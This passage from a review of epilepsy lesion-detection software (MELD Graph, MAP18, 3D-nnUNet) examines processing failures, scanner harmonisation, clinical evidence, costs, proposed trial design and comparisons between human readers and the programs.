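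FreeSurfer sometimes fails completely, and how often seems to depend on the team using it. Esmeraldo and colleagues could not process one of the 85 patients in the public Bonn collection, while the Washington team that tested the older MELD classifier could not process 17. Different software versions may explain the difference, or one team may have worked harder to fix failed runs.

### Lesions that show mainly on FLAIR

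Esmeraldo's radiologists rated each lesion's visibility from 0 to 10, separately for T1-weighted and FLAIR images. The more a lesion's FLAIR score exceeded its T1 score, the more likely MELD Graph was to miss it. The correlation was weak ($r=-0.24$ in 76 patients), so the difference in scores accounts for only about 6% of the variation in detection. The p-value was 0.036, but the study ran ten tests of this kind, so the correlation could be due to chance.

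The finding is still plausible, because FLAIR is optional in MELD Graph, which takes most of its measurements from the T1-weighted scan. Surface reconstruction also failed more often for lesions that were clearer on FLAIR. But these failures don't explain every case. The program missed one frontal dysplasia with a transmantle sign that was obvious on FLAIR, even though FreeSurfer had traced the cortex adequately.

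Giving FLAIR more weight could make the results less stable. The MELD Project came to favour T1-weighted scans after seeing inconsistent results, including different outputs for the same patient scanned at different times. The developers found that FLAIR images vary even on a single scanner. They also found that FreeSurfer's processing sometimes added large bright or dark artefacts to the FLAIR image, which distorted the surfaces. They advise users to check the processed FLAIR image for these artefacts, since the original in the PACS would look normal.

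### When the scanner or its settings change

The scans a hospital uses for harmonisation must all come from the same scanner with the same settings, according to the MELD Project's *Compute the harmonisation parameters for a new scanner*. The guide lists the scanner, the sequence and the FreeSurfer version as sources of bias, so a hospital that changes any of them should ideally harmonise again. Reconstructing 20 brains one at a time, at six to eight hours each, takes five to seven days.

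The hospital also has to wait until it has scanned 20 suitable people with the new settings. Until then, it can run MELD Graph unharmonised and accept more false marks. A hospital that also uses AID-HS, the program for hippocampal sclerosis (HS), has to harmonise it separately. AID-HS's *Compute the harmonisation parameters for a new scanner* requires people without hippocampal abnormalities, which rules out some of an epilepsy clinic's patients.

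In 2024, the Charité changed its FLAIR sequence to one that gave finer images but took 7 minutes 44 seconds instead of 5 minutes 12 seconds. Dell'Orco and colleagues knew about the change and harmonised the data from the two versions separately. At another hospital, a radiographer might improve a sequence without knowing that a program depends on it, and the program would keep producing reports as before.

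MELD Graph seemed much more specific with the new FLAIR sequence when the researchers used version 2.2.2 of the software, but the difference disappeared when they repeated the analysis with version 2.2.5, which included small corrections to the surface reconstruction. A hospital that had tested only the earlier version might have concluded that it needed a better FLAIR sequence, when updating the software would have worked as well.

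Some hospitals knowingly run the program on a kind of scan it wasn't trained on. In Freiburg, Urbach and colleagues ran MAP18 on MP2RAGE, a high-contrast type of T1-weighted scan, although its neural network was trained on ordinary T1-weighted scans. The program made false marks in 29 of 40 patients, including 23 in one patient, and the team suspected that the mismatch caused some of these marks. MP2RAGE also takes about eight minutes instead of four, which gives the patient more time to move.

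### Run times and crashes

Kersting and colleagues timed each stage for one patient:

| Program | Preparation | Prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-nnUNet | About 5 minutes | Under 1 minute | About 6 minutes |
| MAP18 | Not timed separately | Not timed separately | About 20 minutes |
| deepFCD | Under 5 minutes | 2 hours | About 2 hours |
| MELD, 2022 | 7 to 9 hours, including 6 to 8 for FreeSurfer | 5 to 10 minutes | 7 to 9 hours |

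MELD Graph also relies on FreeSurfer, so it should take about as long as the older classifier. The developers offer FastSurfer as a faster substitute.

An overnight run hardly matters when surgical assessment takes weeks or months, but if the scan is unusable, staff may not find out until the next morning. With 3D-nnUNet, they could in principle find out while the patient was still in the department and repeat the scan.

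Many crashes have simple causes. MELD Graph can stop at the prediction stage if it has too little memory, and its developers recommend more than 22 gigabytes. They don't support virtual machines, which many hospitals use as servers. Other crashes are harder to explain. FreeSurfer's *Release Notes* describe an occasional licence-reading error that stopped the reconstruction "for no apparent reason" when FreeSurfer used several processor threads.

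False marks can also be obvious. Two of the seven that 3D-nnUNet made at the Charité were outside the brain. Any radiologist would dismiss them immediately, and a simple rule could delete them.

### Returning the result to the radiologist

MELD Graph makes its predictions on a standard template of the cortex, then transfers each mark to the patient's own cortical surface and from there to the original scan. The MELD Project corrected a fault in this transfer after version 2.2.1 and told users how to regenerate their old reports without recalculating the predictions. Such a fault is hard to notice because a misplaced mark looks like an ordinary false alarm. The radiologist sees normal cortex beneath it and may dismiss a correct detection.

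The MELD Project's *Predict FCD-lesion on MRI data* explains that earlier versions of the software stored intermediate results in a shared folder. If someone ran the same patient twice with different harmonisation settings, one set of results could overwrite the other.

The standard output is a PDF report and a separate image file of the marks, which a radiologist would have to open outside the usual viewer. The MELD Project also provides a web-style viewer that users can send to colleagues, but it contains the scans, so it may reveal the patient's identity if nobody has anonymised them. One type of installation lets users merge the marks with the T1-weighted scan for transfer to the PACS.

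Freiburg has automated the whole MAP18 workflow. Its software converts the scan from DICOM to NIfTI, runs MAP18, overlays the result on the patient's images, converts them back to DICOM and stores them in the PACS. The radiologist can scroll through the overlay in the usual viewer, which Urbach and colleagues found took less than a minute. Fifteen of their 40 patients had an FCD, and the senior neuroradiologist noticed four of these only with the overlay.

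The overlay also left out one FCD, so a radiologist who opened only the overlay would have missed it. The lesion was visible in MAP18's junction map, but the neural network had not carried it over to the final probability map.

### Patients and scans outside the program's scope

Clinicians can avoid running MELD Graph on patients with known tuberous sclerosis, but they discover only later that some other patients are unsuitable. Esmeraldo and colleagues excluded 15 of the 51 patients from the IDEAS collection whose tissue had shown FCD, because their lesions lay outside the neocortex, mostly in the hippocampus, which MELD Graph doesn't search. Before surgery, a hospital might have run the program on these patients and taken a blank report as evidence against a lesion.

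The advice on hippocampal sclerosis (HS) is inconsistent. The project's main guide excludes patients with suspected HS, but its *FAQs* allow the program to be used in patients who have both focal cortical dysplasia (FCD) and HS, and warn that it will not detect the HS. Tumours can distort the surface reconstruction and so cause errors elsewhere in the cortex.

The program is also unsuitable for scans taken after brain surgery, because its training data contained no surgical cavities and a cavity is likely to disrupt the surfaces. The developers suggest running it on a scan from before the operation. That could show whether surgeons left behind an area the program marked, but not what has changed since. The MELD Project's *MELD PostOp* describes a separate model, trained on 965 postoperative scans, that outlines the surgical cavity. It doesn't replace a search for remaining dysplasia.

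Very young children's scans are hard to analyse for any program that depends on the contrast between grey and white matter, because that contrast is still developing. Four of the five borderline reconstructions at the Charité came from children aged one or two. FreeSurfer is less reliable at these ages, and MELD Graph uses the same atlas of the cortex for everyone. Dell'Orco and colleagues also suspect that 20 children are too few for harmonisation, because the cortex changes so quickly with age. They found no significant link between age and errors across all 70 children, but a study of that size could easily miss one. 3D-nnUNet avoids surface reconstruction, but the youngest person in its developers' dataset was three.

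Movement affects patients of all ages. In Esmeraldo's study, poorer T1-weighted images had more surface failures, although the correlation was weak ($\rho=-0.19$). The effect may be larger in daily practice, because researchers usually leave out the worst scans. A radiographer can often fix this by repeating the scan, but a young child may need an anaesthetic to keep still.

### Updates and staff time

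The MELD Project asks users to move to version 2.2.4 or later and plans to stop supporting older versions. It announces faults and new releases by email to registered users, so a hospital could miss a warning if the person who registered has left. Updating from version 2.2.1 also means downloading new test data, which overwrites the patient list and the table of personal details. Both are lost unless the user has saved copies.

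Greve (2026) writes in *FreeSurfer 8.2.0 release* that the new version gives the same reconstruction as before when run in the same way, but no longer supports the CentOS 7 operating system. MELD Graph accepts existing reconstructions from FreeSurfer 6.0 or 7.2, so a hospital cannot assume that it will work with version 8.2.0.

Hospitals have published little about how much staff time the software takes. At the Charité, two people checked the surfaces, in addition to the neuroradiologist and the paediatric neurologist who reviewed the results. In Freiburg, Bücheler and colleagues credit two co-authors with helping to set up the software and list the hospital's IT service among the paper's affiliations. Neither group reports the hours. The "within a minute" reported from Freiburg covers only reading the overlay. Esmeraldo and colleagues say that inspecting surfaces is time-consuming and unfamiliar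 to most clinicians.

### What local checks can and cannot fix

Hospitals can catch many of these faults with ordinary precautions. One person can confirm the patient's identity and the chosen images before each run. The radiology department can tell whoever runs the program before changing a sequence. Reviewing each mark with the developers' routine can expose surface errors around it.

The MELD Project supplies a test that users should repeat after each software update, but it uses the project's own data and cannot show whether the program still works with the hospital's scanner. A hospital could keep about 20 of its own scans, some with known lesions and some without, and rerun them after every update. Staff would then know before the next patient's report if any of the software's marks had moved or disappeared. A hospital using research software has to organise this monitoring itself.

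Reports with no marks are the hardest to check, because the developers' checking routine starts from a mark. It would have missed the surface failures in all four unmarked patients who had them in Esmeraldo's study. For these reports, staff could at least examine the surfaces in the region suggested by the EEG and the patient's seizures.

Most errors would remain even if every cortical surface were reconstructed perfectly. Surfaces were adequate in 15 of the 19 patients in whom the software marked nothing, and 74 of the 88 false clusters in controls were on adequate surfaces. Bücheler and colleagues report another miss that better checking might not have prevented, a frontal dysplasia of 27 millilitres. They suggest that such a large lesion may lack the local contrast that MELD Graph uses for detection. MAP18, which doesn't use cortical surfaces, marked part of it.

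Fixing these errors requires changes to the algorithm. Esmeraldo and colleagues propose giving FLAIR a larger role and testing newer methods of tracing the cortex. 3D-nnUNet already uses FLAIR directly and needs no surfaces, but it found fewer lesions than MELD Graph at the Charité. Using a better surface method in MELD Graph would require its developers to correct the training data and retrain the network, because they trained it on FreeSurfer's surfaces, which probably contained some of the same errors.

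## Whether the tools change surgery and its results

The most direct evidence that detection software can change surgery comes from a study of 19 children in London, where the software changed the operation for one child. Other teams have run software on scans from daily practice, or compared the areas it marked with the places where seizures were found to start. None of the studies below compared patients whose doctors saw the software's marks with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

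### Extra electrodes for marked areas

The London study, *Lesion detection in epilepsy surgery* by Chari and colleagues, enrolled 20 children aged 4 to 18 at Great Ormond Street Hospital who were about to have SEEG. Children there typically have 5 to 18 electrodes in place for 5 to 15 days, and the recordings identify a focus in about 75% of cases, according to the study's Health Research Authority registration, *MELD as an Adjunct for SEEG Trajectories (MAST Trial)*.

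The surgical team first planned the electrodes as usual. They then ran each child's scan through an early MELD classifier trained only on patients from the same hospital. After a neuroradiologist ruled out artefacts, the team considered the three highest-ranked clusters. If the planned electrodes would miss any of these, the surgeons could add up to three more electrodes. They could not move or drop a planned electrode, so every child still received the usual investigation.

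One child did not go on to have SEEG. The results for the others are below, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

| Result | Children | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marked cluster lay in the seizure-onset zone | 4 of 19 | 21% | 6% to 46% |
| An added electrode recorded from the seizure-onset zone | 1 of 19 | 5% | 0.1% to 26% |
| The resection changed | 1 of 19 | 5% | 0.1% to 26% |
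| Harm from the added electrodes | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0% to 34% |

In three of the four children with a correct mark, the team had already planned an electrode at the marked site, so the software gave new and correct information about one child. That child's surgeons changed the boundaries of the resection, and the child was seizure-free a year later, but there is no way to know whether the original resection would also have worked. The software did not increase the number of children in whom SEEG found a seizure-onset zone, so the added electrode presumably refined the boundary of a zone that the planned electrodes had already found.

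The surgeons placed 16 extra electrodes in nine children, and in eight of them these electrodes recorded no seizure onset. There were no complications, which is reassuring but expected: NeurologyLive, a trade publication, cites a 0.2% risk of symptomatic bleeding per electrode, so 16 electrodes have about a 3% chance of causing a bleed. If every changed resection required 16 extra electrodes, there would be roughly one bleed for every 31 changed resections. Many families would probably accept that risk, but the estimate is based on a single changed resection and could be far off.

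The study was an early stage in IDEAL, a framework for introducing surgical innovations step by step. This stage tests whether a procedure is workable and safe enough to study further. With 19 children and no control group, Chari and colleagues could not have measured a benefit of ordinary size, so the software may still be useful. But their results show that when it marks an area correctly, an experienced team often already knows about it.

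### Why the earlier figures looked better

The same hospital had reported much more encouraging results three years earlier. *Planning stereoelectroencephalography using automated lesion detection* (Wagstyl, Adler and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 34 children who had already had SEEG. The recordings had located a seizure-onset zone in the cortex in 21 of them, and the software marked a cluster within 10 mm of that zone in 13 of the 21 (62%). It matched the seizure-onset zone in seven of the eight children whose tissue later showed FCD.

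Those 13 matches could not have helped anyone, because the team had placed an electrode beside each one without using the software. The 62% also excludes the 13 children in whom SEEG found either no single zone in the cortex or one deep in the temporal lobe, which this program doesn't analyse. Nobody knows before SEEG which children those will be. Across all 34 children, the software matched the seizure-onset zone in 38%, compared with 21% in the prospective study. With groups this small, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

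The software matched the seizure-onset zone in only two of the seven children whose scans showed no lesion, compared with 11 of the other 14. In those 14, radiologists had by then seen some abnormality, although it was doubtful or conflicted with other tests. Only one child with a negative scan had a confirmed FCD, and it was the only confirmed FCD that the software missed. Seven children are too few to establish a rate, but a new target would help most in patients with negative scans.

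Wagstyl and colleagues estimated that covering the top three clusters in all 34 children would take a total of 14 extra electrodes. They also calculated that surgeons would need to implant electrodes in 26 patients for one to gain a new target where SEEG would otherwise have missed the seizure-onset zone. By that estimate, the prospective study had too few patients to expect even one such case.

A hospital that did not develop the software got similar results. *The utility of Multicentre Epilepsy Lesion Detection (MELD) algorithm* (Goel, Seri and colleagues, 2024) reports running it on the old scans of 28 MRI-negative children who had had SEEG in Birmingham. It marked something in 14 of them. In four, a mark matched either the seizure-onset zone or the irritative zone, the tissue that produces abnormal discharges between seizures. Sixteen children had surgery, and in one the mark coincided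 with the tissue surgeons removed. That child had an FCD that radiologists had not seen, and became completely seizure-free. Goel and colleagues think the software needs more work before it adds to diagnosis.

All three groups consist of children already chosen for SEEG, which probably makes the software look less useful than it is. If the software helps a radiologist find a lesion that is obvious once pointed out, and the EEG findings match, the child may have surgery without SEEG. SEEG studies leave out these successes, along with anyone who was never referred because a scan looked normal.

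### Two tests on routine scans

Two other papers, both on the same convolutional network, describe their studies as prospective, but the studies tested the network's accuracy, not its effect on care.

In the first study, *Automated detection and segmentation of focal cortical dysplasias (FCDs) with artificial intelligence*, House and colleagues (2021) trained the network and then applied it to 100 consecutive scans of people with focal epilepsy from daily practice. The study was prospective in the sense that the test scans arrived in the ordinary course of work and nobody picked out the clear cases, which is a real advantage over most of the accuracy studies. Only nine of the 100 people had an FCD, so the true proportion in a clinic may be well below the one in five assumed in the earlier calculations.

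The network found seven of the nine FCDs (78%), while the radiologists' reports had mentioned three. But it also flagged 86 of the 91 people without an FCD, a specificity of 5.5%. The radiologists had wrongly suggested an FCD in five of those 91. A doctor who followed up every flagged scan would have checked 93 people to find seven lesions.

The reference standard was also weak. An epileptologist decided which patients had an FCD by reviewing the results of an older kind of computer analysis alongside the other clinical findings, so the older analysis scored 100% by construction. If the epileptologist was wrong about some of the six lesions missing from the radiologists' reports, the radiologists did better than 33% and the network may have done worse than 78%.

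The follow-up, *Development and prospective clinical validation of a convolutional neural network* (2024), used 300 scans from daily practice: 30 with FCD, 150 normal and 120 with some other abnormality. "Prospective" in the title refers to how the scans were collected. The researchers divided the scans into three subsets, tested the network on each, and added scans from the subsets to its training data along the way. The best version reached 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, with 0.41 false clusters per scan.

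This is a large improvement, and including 120 patients with other abnormalities makes the test more realistic than one on healthy volunteers. At those rates the network would flag 27 of the 30 people with an FCD and 81 of the 270 without, so a quarter of the people flagged would have an FCD. The 90% may come from a very small sample. If the subsets were equal in size and only the last was new to the final version, the network found nine lesions out of ten, with a confidence interval from about 56% to nearly 100%. The researchers also seem to have assembled the collection to fit a plan, since the group sizes are exactly round, whereas the 2021 series was consecutive.

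Neither study reports whether any patient's treatment changed. A fully prospective evaluation would have to give doctors the AI output while they were still deciding what to do.

### Children who became seizure-free

The most persuasive accounts are of individual children. One is the Melbourne girl whose surgeons removed a bottom-of-sulcus dysplasia. Ripart describes another child, in Bristol, who had 20 seizures a day and a negative MRI. MELD marked a spot consistent with the video recordings of the seizures. Doctors used SEEG and then thermocoagulation, which destroys a little tissue by heating it through the implanted electrodes. The child had no seizures for the next month, and the team planned a resection.

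A month without seizures is a striking change for a child who had 20 a day, but it is far too short to call the epilepsy cured. SEEG had also guided the treatment, so much of the evidence that this was the right spot came from the electrodes.

CURE Epilepsy's *AI Tool Helps Researchers Treat Child Epilepsy*, a summary by an American research charity, reports that a team at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne developed its MRI and PET tool on 54 patients with bottom-of-sulcus dysplasia. Radiologists had previously missed the lesion in more than 80% of them. Twelve had surgery, and 11 became seizure-free.

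The 11 of 12 (92%) measures how well surgery works for a small, well-defined lesion that a good team has located, and surgery for such lesions usually works well. It is not a success rate for the AI, because all 54 patients already had a diagnosis of dysplasia when the team used their scans to build the tool. To credit the tool, one would need to know how many of the 12 would have stayed undiagnosed without it.

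These cases show that a program can mark a lesion that several readers missed, that doctors can confirm it, and that a child can stop having seizures after surgery. Before the first such case, it was reasonable to doubt that the lesions these programs find are the ones causing the seizures.

Published cases can't give a rate of benefit, because nobody has counted the patients who gained nothing. Suppose 100 hospitals have each run the software on 20 patients, and five successes have been published. If those were the only successes among the 2,000 patients, the rate would be 0.25%. If doctors had published only one success in 40, it would be 10%. The published cases are equally consistent with both rates. Harms are probably even harder to see in this evidence than benefits, because doctors have little reason to publish a case in which the software's mark led them to implant an electrode that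 found nothing useful.

### The claimed saving of £55,000

The King's College London press release gave no calculation for its £55,000 figure, so anyone outside the team can only look for a cost of about that size.

Khoo, Martin and colleagues added up National Health Service (NHS) tariffs for adults assessed at a London hospital in *Cost of presurgical evaluation for epilepsy surgery*. The median cost was £9,138 across all patients, but £49,881 for the 14 who had electrodes placed inside the skull. The middle half of that group cost between £47,505 and £56,188, so £55,000 is roughly what the NHS pays to assess one complex patient. The press release may have used this figure, but that is a guess.

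Any saving would depend on software making the electrodes unnecessary, but in the London children it led to greater use of electrodes. Patients spared the electrodes would still need the scans, the EEG recording and the clinic visits. Khoo and colleagues put the extra cost of the electrodes alone at about £40,000, though prices have risen since they studied patients from 2017. Only 14 of the 90 people with a final decision had the electrodes, so if software spared one in ten of those 14, the average saving would be about £620 per person assessed, before paying anyone to run the software.

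A second possibility is that the saving comes from curing the epilepsy. That doesn't fit the best British figures either. Bonnon, Kopanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Is resective surgery cost-effective for adults with epilepsy?*, modelled lifetime costs using assessment records of 762 adults at ten centres:

| Lifetime cost per person | Surgery | Medicines only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | £20,823 | £0 | +£20,823 |
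| Operation, reoperations and complications | £14,683 | £0 | +£14,683 |
| Epilepsy medicines | £14,522 | £20,022 | −£5,500 |
| Hospital admissions | £3,254 | £6,951 | −£3,697 |
| Outpatient appointments | £3,631 | £5,517 | −£1,887 |
| Total | £56,911 | £32,490 | about +£24,400 |

Better seizure control saves around £11,000 over a patient's lifetime, but the assessment and operation cost about three times as much, partly because the assessment figure includes the many people who turn out to be unsuitable for surgery. A tool that brings more adults to surgery will therefore probably raise NHS spending. Savings may be larger for children, who live longer with the results, and the estimates exclude lost earnings.

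In Bonnon and colleagues' model, surgery adds 2.15 quality-adjusted life-years at £11,348 each, below Britain's usual £20,000 limit for good value. That cost depends heavily on the share of assessed patients who reach surgery, which was 41% in the ten centres. At 60%, the cost falls to £8,042, and at 26% it rises to £16,389. Software could therefore improve the value of an epilepsy service by finding operable lesions in people already under assessment, or reduce it if false marks bring in many people who go through the tests and never have an operation. The model did not include software, but its results suggest that the number of wasted assessments matters more than the price of running a program.

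### What better scans and expert readers find

Some of the lesions credited to software might have been found without it, given a better scan and a specialist to read it. The Australian Epilepsy Project gives an idea of how many. It scanned 1,330 adults at seven sites with one 3-tesla protocol based on the ILAE's HARNESS images, and subspecialist neuroradiologists read the scans by eye. *Epileptogenic lesions in the Australian epilepsy project* (Vaughan, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) compared these readings with earlier clinical reports for 682 people with seizures.

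In 62 of them (9.1%), the new reading found a lesion of a kind strongly linked to epilepsy that the earlier report had not mentioned. The reverse happened in 1.6%. The newly found lesions included FCD, HS, small tumours and abnormal blood vessels. A further 9.8% had a new finding of uncertain importance, mostly small bulges of brain through the skull base at the tip of the temporal lobe. Since 6.6% of healthy volunteers also had these bulges, many are probably harmless.

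The median gap between the two scans was about 11 months, so a few lesions may have developed between them. When the researchers excluded everyone with a lesion that could have developed in adulthood, the share with a newly detected lesion was still 6.1%. They couldn't separate the effect of the scan from that of the reader, because nobody reread the old images. The readers also often knew where doctors suspected the seizures began. Most of these people had no surgery or SEEG to confirm that the lesion caused their epilepsy.

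No detection program has a figure comparable to the 9.1%. Developers report the share of known FCDs that their program marks, while Vaughan's figure is the share of all patients who had a new finding of any kind. Only 59% of Vaughan's 682 patients had drug-resistant epilepsy, and the rest had recently had their first seizure or a new diagnosis. The project does show that a hospital can find a useful number of overlooked lesions without AI, using sequences that take 27 to 32 minutes on a 3-tesla scanner. An evaluation that uses ordinary scans and reports as its baseline will credit the software with some lesions that could have been found without it.

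The software was still useful with a stronger magnet in the one study that tried both. *Enhanced detection of subtle cortical abnormalities in focal epilepsy* describes 33 patients in Florence whose 3-tesla scans looked normal to experts. The experts found a subtle abnormality in two patients when they examined 7-tesla images by eye. MELD Graph, run on the same images, marked a cluster in the suspected region in 15.

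This is the best evidence here that software can add something to a better scan, but "in the suspected region" is a lenient test. That region was the area indicated by the seizures and EEG, and some of the software's marks will have landed there by chance. Only a minority of the full group had tissue or SEEG results. The researchers excluded five other patients with normal 3-tesla scans because of poor images or failed processing. Counting those as failures gives 15 of 38, or 39%. The older scans came from machines with 8-channel head coils, while nearly all the Australian scans used 64 channels, so a modern 3-tesla scan might have shown some of the lesions without the stronger magnet.

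MR fingerprinting measures how quickly the tissue at each point recovers after a radio pulse. Ordinary images show only relative brightness, so fingerprinting allows a more direct comparison with healthy brains. Cleveland Clinic's *MR Fingerprinting Shows Potential to Reshape FCD Detection and Epileptogenicity Mapping* (2026) summarises a study by its own researchers of 44 patients with confirmed FCD and 70 healthy people. A program that used fingerprinting together with ordinary images found 71.4% of the lesions, while the official radiology reports had mentioned 57%.

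That comparison mixes two changes, since the program had both an extra ten-minute scan and a different way of reading. More usefully, adding fingerprinting to the program's other inputs cut the number of false clusters, in some comparisons by more than half. In a separate group, Cleveland Clinic describes a patient whose visible malformation turned out not to cause the seizures. Fingerprinting showed abnormal values in a different area that looked normal on the ordinary scan, and SEEG confirmed that the seizures started there. FCD detectors don't show which of several abnormal areas to treat. Fingerprinting would help with that if this result held up in larger groups, but so far the evidence comes from four patients with complex malformations.

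### A trial that would settle the question

The London team had planned to follow its pilot with a small randomised trial at several centres, comparing how often SEEG finds a seizure-onset zone with and without the software. The Health Research Authority's *AI-enhanced LF-MRI in Epilepsy* lists a related one-year University College London study of low-field scanners, whose weaker magnets produce poorer images that AI then enhances. The Australian project recruited people who could be followed for two years, so its last follow-ups should fall in 2027. Running a detector on its stored scans would be a cheap way to learn what software adds to a good protocol and a good reader, but it wouldn't show whether the software's marks change anyone's treatment.

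A trial of these tools should enrol children and adults with drug-resistant focal epilepsy who are being assessed for surgery and whose scan shows no clear lesion. Everyone would first have a HARNESS scan and a specialist reading, so that the researchers don't credit the software with anything these steps would find. The researchers would then run the software on every scan and randomise the patients. The surgical team would see the software's report for one group, but for the other it would stay sealed until the team had decided on a treatment.

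A report with marks makes people look at the scan again, and a second look may find lesions whether or not the marks are accurate. The specialists should therefore reread the control group's scans too, for about as long, without the marks. Before and after this second look, both teams would write down where they think the seizures start and what they plan to do. Those notes would show whether the software changed a decision or only matched one already made.

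The main outcome should be seizure freedom, counted in everyone randomised, including people who never have an operation. Otherwise a program that sent only the easiest patients to surgery would look excellent. Someone who doesn't know a patient's group should assess their seizures. The trial should also record how long the decision took, quality of life, memory, language and costs.

The harms that studies should count are extra electrodes that recorded nothing useful, bleeding, infection, new disabilities, and resections in which the pathologist found no abnormality. Reports that mark no lesion could also do harm if they lead clinicians to stop looking too early. The analysis should include patients whose scans the software can't process.

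The size of the trial depends on how much difference one expects. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who become seizure-free without and with the software. The Geneva figures give a rough starting point. Of 168 MRI-negative patients there, 23 were free of disabling seizures after surgery, or 14%. That ignores people who improved on medicines, so the real starting point may be somewhat higher.

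| Who is randomised | Seizure-free without software | With software | Total patients randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | 14% | 19% | About 1,720 |
| Everyone eligible | 14% | 24% | About 480 |
| Only those with a mark | 14% | 34% | About 140, from 280 scanned |

The first row gives the trial size needed if the software helps one patient in 20, close to the one in 19 whose resection changed in London. A trial that large would be very hard to run in this field. The second row is for twice the benefit, and a trial of that size looks feasible. About 22 of the 90 adults in Khoo's study had normal scans. If 22 such patients is roughly a year's intake, ten hospitals of that size could recruit 480 in a little over two years, provided nearly all agreed. Allowing for refusals and dropouts, 15 to 20 hospitals would be safer.

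The last row shows a trial with the same benefit as the second, but which randomises only patients with at least one mark, assuming that half have one, as in Birmingham. This trial is much smaller because it leaves out people whose care the software could hardly improve, but it would miss the harm from blank reports. A sensible compromise would be to randomise everyone and plan a separate analysis of patients with marks, which is possible because the software runs in both groups.

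Time is a bigger obstacle to a trial than patient numbers. Assessment in Khoo's study took a median of 30 months, and nearly five years for people who had electrodes placed inside the skull. A trial that measured seizures two years after randomisation would end before many patients had surgery. Four or five years would be more realistic, but by then hospitals would be using a different version of the software. The researchers could publish an earlier result on whether the clinical team found a surgical target and offered surgery within a year. They could also keep the scans and run newer versions of the software on them, to see whether the areas it marks have changed enough to cast doubt on the trial's result.

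Testing the software in general hospitals would need a second trial. It would randomise whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because what a radiologist learns from the marks on one patient's scan carries over to the next. The primary outcome would be referral to an epilepsy centre, and the trial would have to count people referred because of a false mark as carefully as those with a real lesion.

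Two reporting guidelines would make such studies easier to judge. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. Researchers following it report who used the system and how, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the system changed during the study. The London pilot is this kind of study, but it began recruiting in 2020, before the guideline existed. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for randomised trials to cover the software version, the rules for choosing and rejecting scans, the skill users need, how the output fed into decisions, and an analysis of the software's mistakes.

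For lesion detection, those items address many of the reporting gaps that made the earlier results hard to interpret, such as which version of MELD a team ran and what happened to scans that failed. But the guidelines only cover what researchers report, so a trial could follow CONSORT-AI fully and still compare software on a good scan with a hurried human reading of a poor one.

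## How clinicians judge and rely on the output

How much detection software can add depends on how many lesions clinicians find without it. In *A Quantitative Comparison Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walger, Bauer and colleagues (2024) measured this by asking 28 people to read the scans of 146 patients with FCD and 34 healthy controls. Five were experts with an average of nine years' experience, 20 were doctors with about two years' experience, and three had no medical training. The experts found 68% of the lesions and the less experienced doctors found 47%.

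Three programs searched the same scans and found 32%, 51% and 72% of the lesions. The one that found 72% also made more than 13 false marks per person, so few clinicians would call it better than an expert. Human readers did better when the cortex was thick or there was a transmantle sign, while the programs responded more to abnormal folding or a blurred border between grey and white matter. If clinicians and software tend to miss different lesions, using both should find more lesions than using either alone.

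### The public benchmark

Scans from 85 of these patients are public. Walger, Schmitz and colleagues (2025), in *A public benchmark for human performance*, reported the readers' results on those 85 separately, so that developers can test new software on the same scans. They also picked out 28 of the 85 as a harder test:

| Readers | Lesions found, all 85 patients | Lesions found, hard set of 28 |
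|---|---|---|
| Experts (5) | 68% | 49% |
| Less experienced doctors (20) | 45% | 26% |
| No medical training (3) | 27% | 5% |

Specialty mattered too. Neuroradiologists found 64% of the lesions in the full set, epileptologists 51% and general radiologists 43%.

The experts' 49% will probably become the figure for new programs to beat, but it is easier to beat than it looks. The hard set includes 13 patients chosen because no more than three of the 28 readers had found their lesion. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, so the same experts would likely do a little better on equally subtle lesions chosen another way. The result also depends on the scoring rule, which required readers to draw a box that matched the lesion reasonably well. Counting any overlap as a hit raises the experts' result to 60%.

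The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes the clinical task hard. All 85 patients had a proven or suspected type II lesion, and there are no healthy controls, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms in people without FCD. The readers' scores come from scans alone, but in the full study both groups of doctors found more lesions after seeing the clinical notes.

### Pairs calculated afterwards

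The Bonn team also calculated what pairs would have found. Compared with one expert, two experts would have found 13% more lesions, an expert with a program up to 19% more, and a less experienced doctor with a program up to 13% more. If these are relative increases, two experts would find about 77% of the lesions, and an expert with the most helpful program about 81%.

Two experts together would find 90% of the lesions if their misses were unrelated. Pairs find fewer, so experts evidently tend to miss the same lesions, which is a reason to pair an expert with something that searches differently.

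However, the readers worked without seeing the programs' marks, and Walger and colleagues combined the two sets of results in the analysis. They presumably counted every lesion that either a reader or a program found. This assumes that a clinician would recognise every correct mark and that the false marks would not make the clinician's reading worse, which is a lot to assume with 13 false marks per person. The 19% is better read as roughly the most that a clinician could gain by adopting the program's correct marks.

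### When radiologists saw the marks

In the Freiburg study of MAP18, a neuroradiologist with more than 20 years' experience read every scan unaided before opening the overlay, which revealed four more dysplasias. Two of those four patients went on to have SEEG and surgery. The SEEG electrodes confirmed that the marked areas were producing seizures, and the tissue showed mild malformations of the cortex, which are closely related to FCD. The other two patients have no tissue results because one became seizure-free on medicines and the other received a nerve stimulator.

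This is decent evidence that marks can help even a very experienced reader. But Urbach and colleagues did not compare this with having the neuroradiologist reread the scans without the marks, and a second look alone might have found some of the four. The person who saw the overlay also decided whether a dysplasia was there.

*Integrating standard epilepsy protocol, ASL-perfusion, MP2RAGE/EDGE and the MELD-FCD classifier* (Pastore, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study at Great Ormond Street Hospital. Two paediatric neuroradiologists scored five kinds of MRI image from children whose earlier scans had been negative. FLAIR was the most useful, and arterial spin labelling, which maps blood flow, was the least useful. The older MELD classifier marked 69.2% of the lesions, consistent with 9 of 13. In one child it marked a subtle dysplasia that both neuroradiologists had overlooked,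 and this changed the child's treatment.

The study included only children in whom tissue or SEEG later confirmed a malformation, so it can't show how often the two neuroradiologists would have accepted a false mark.

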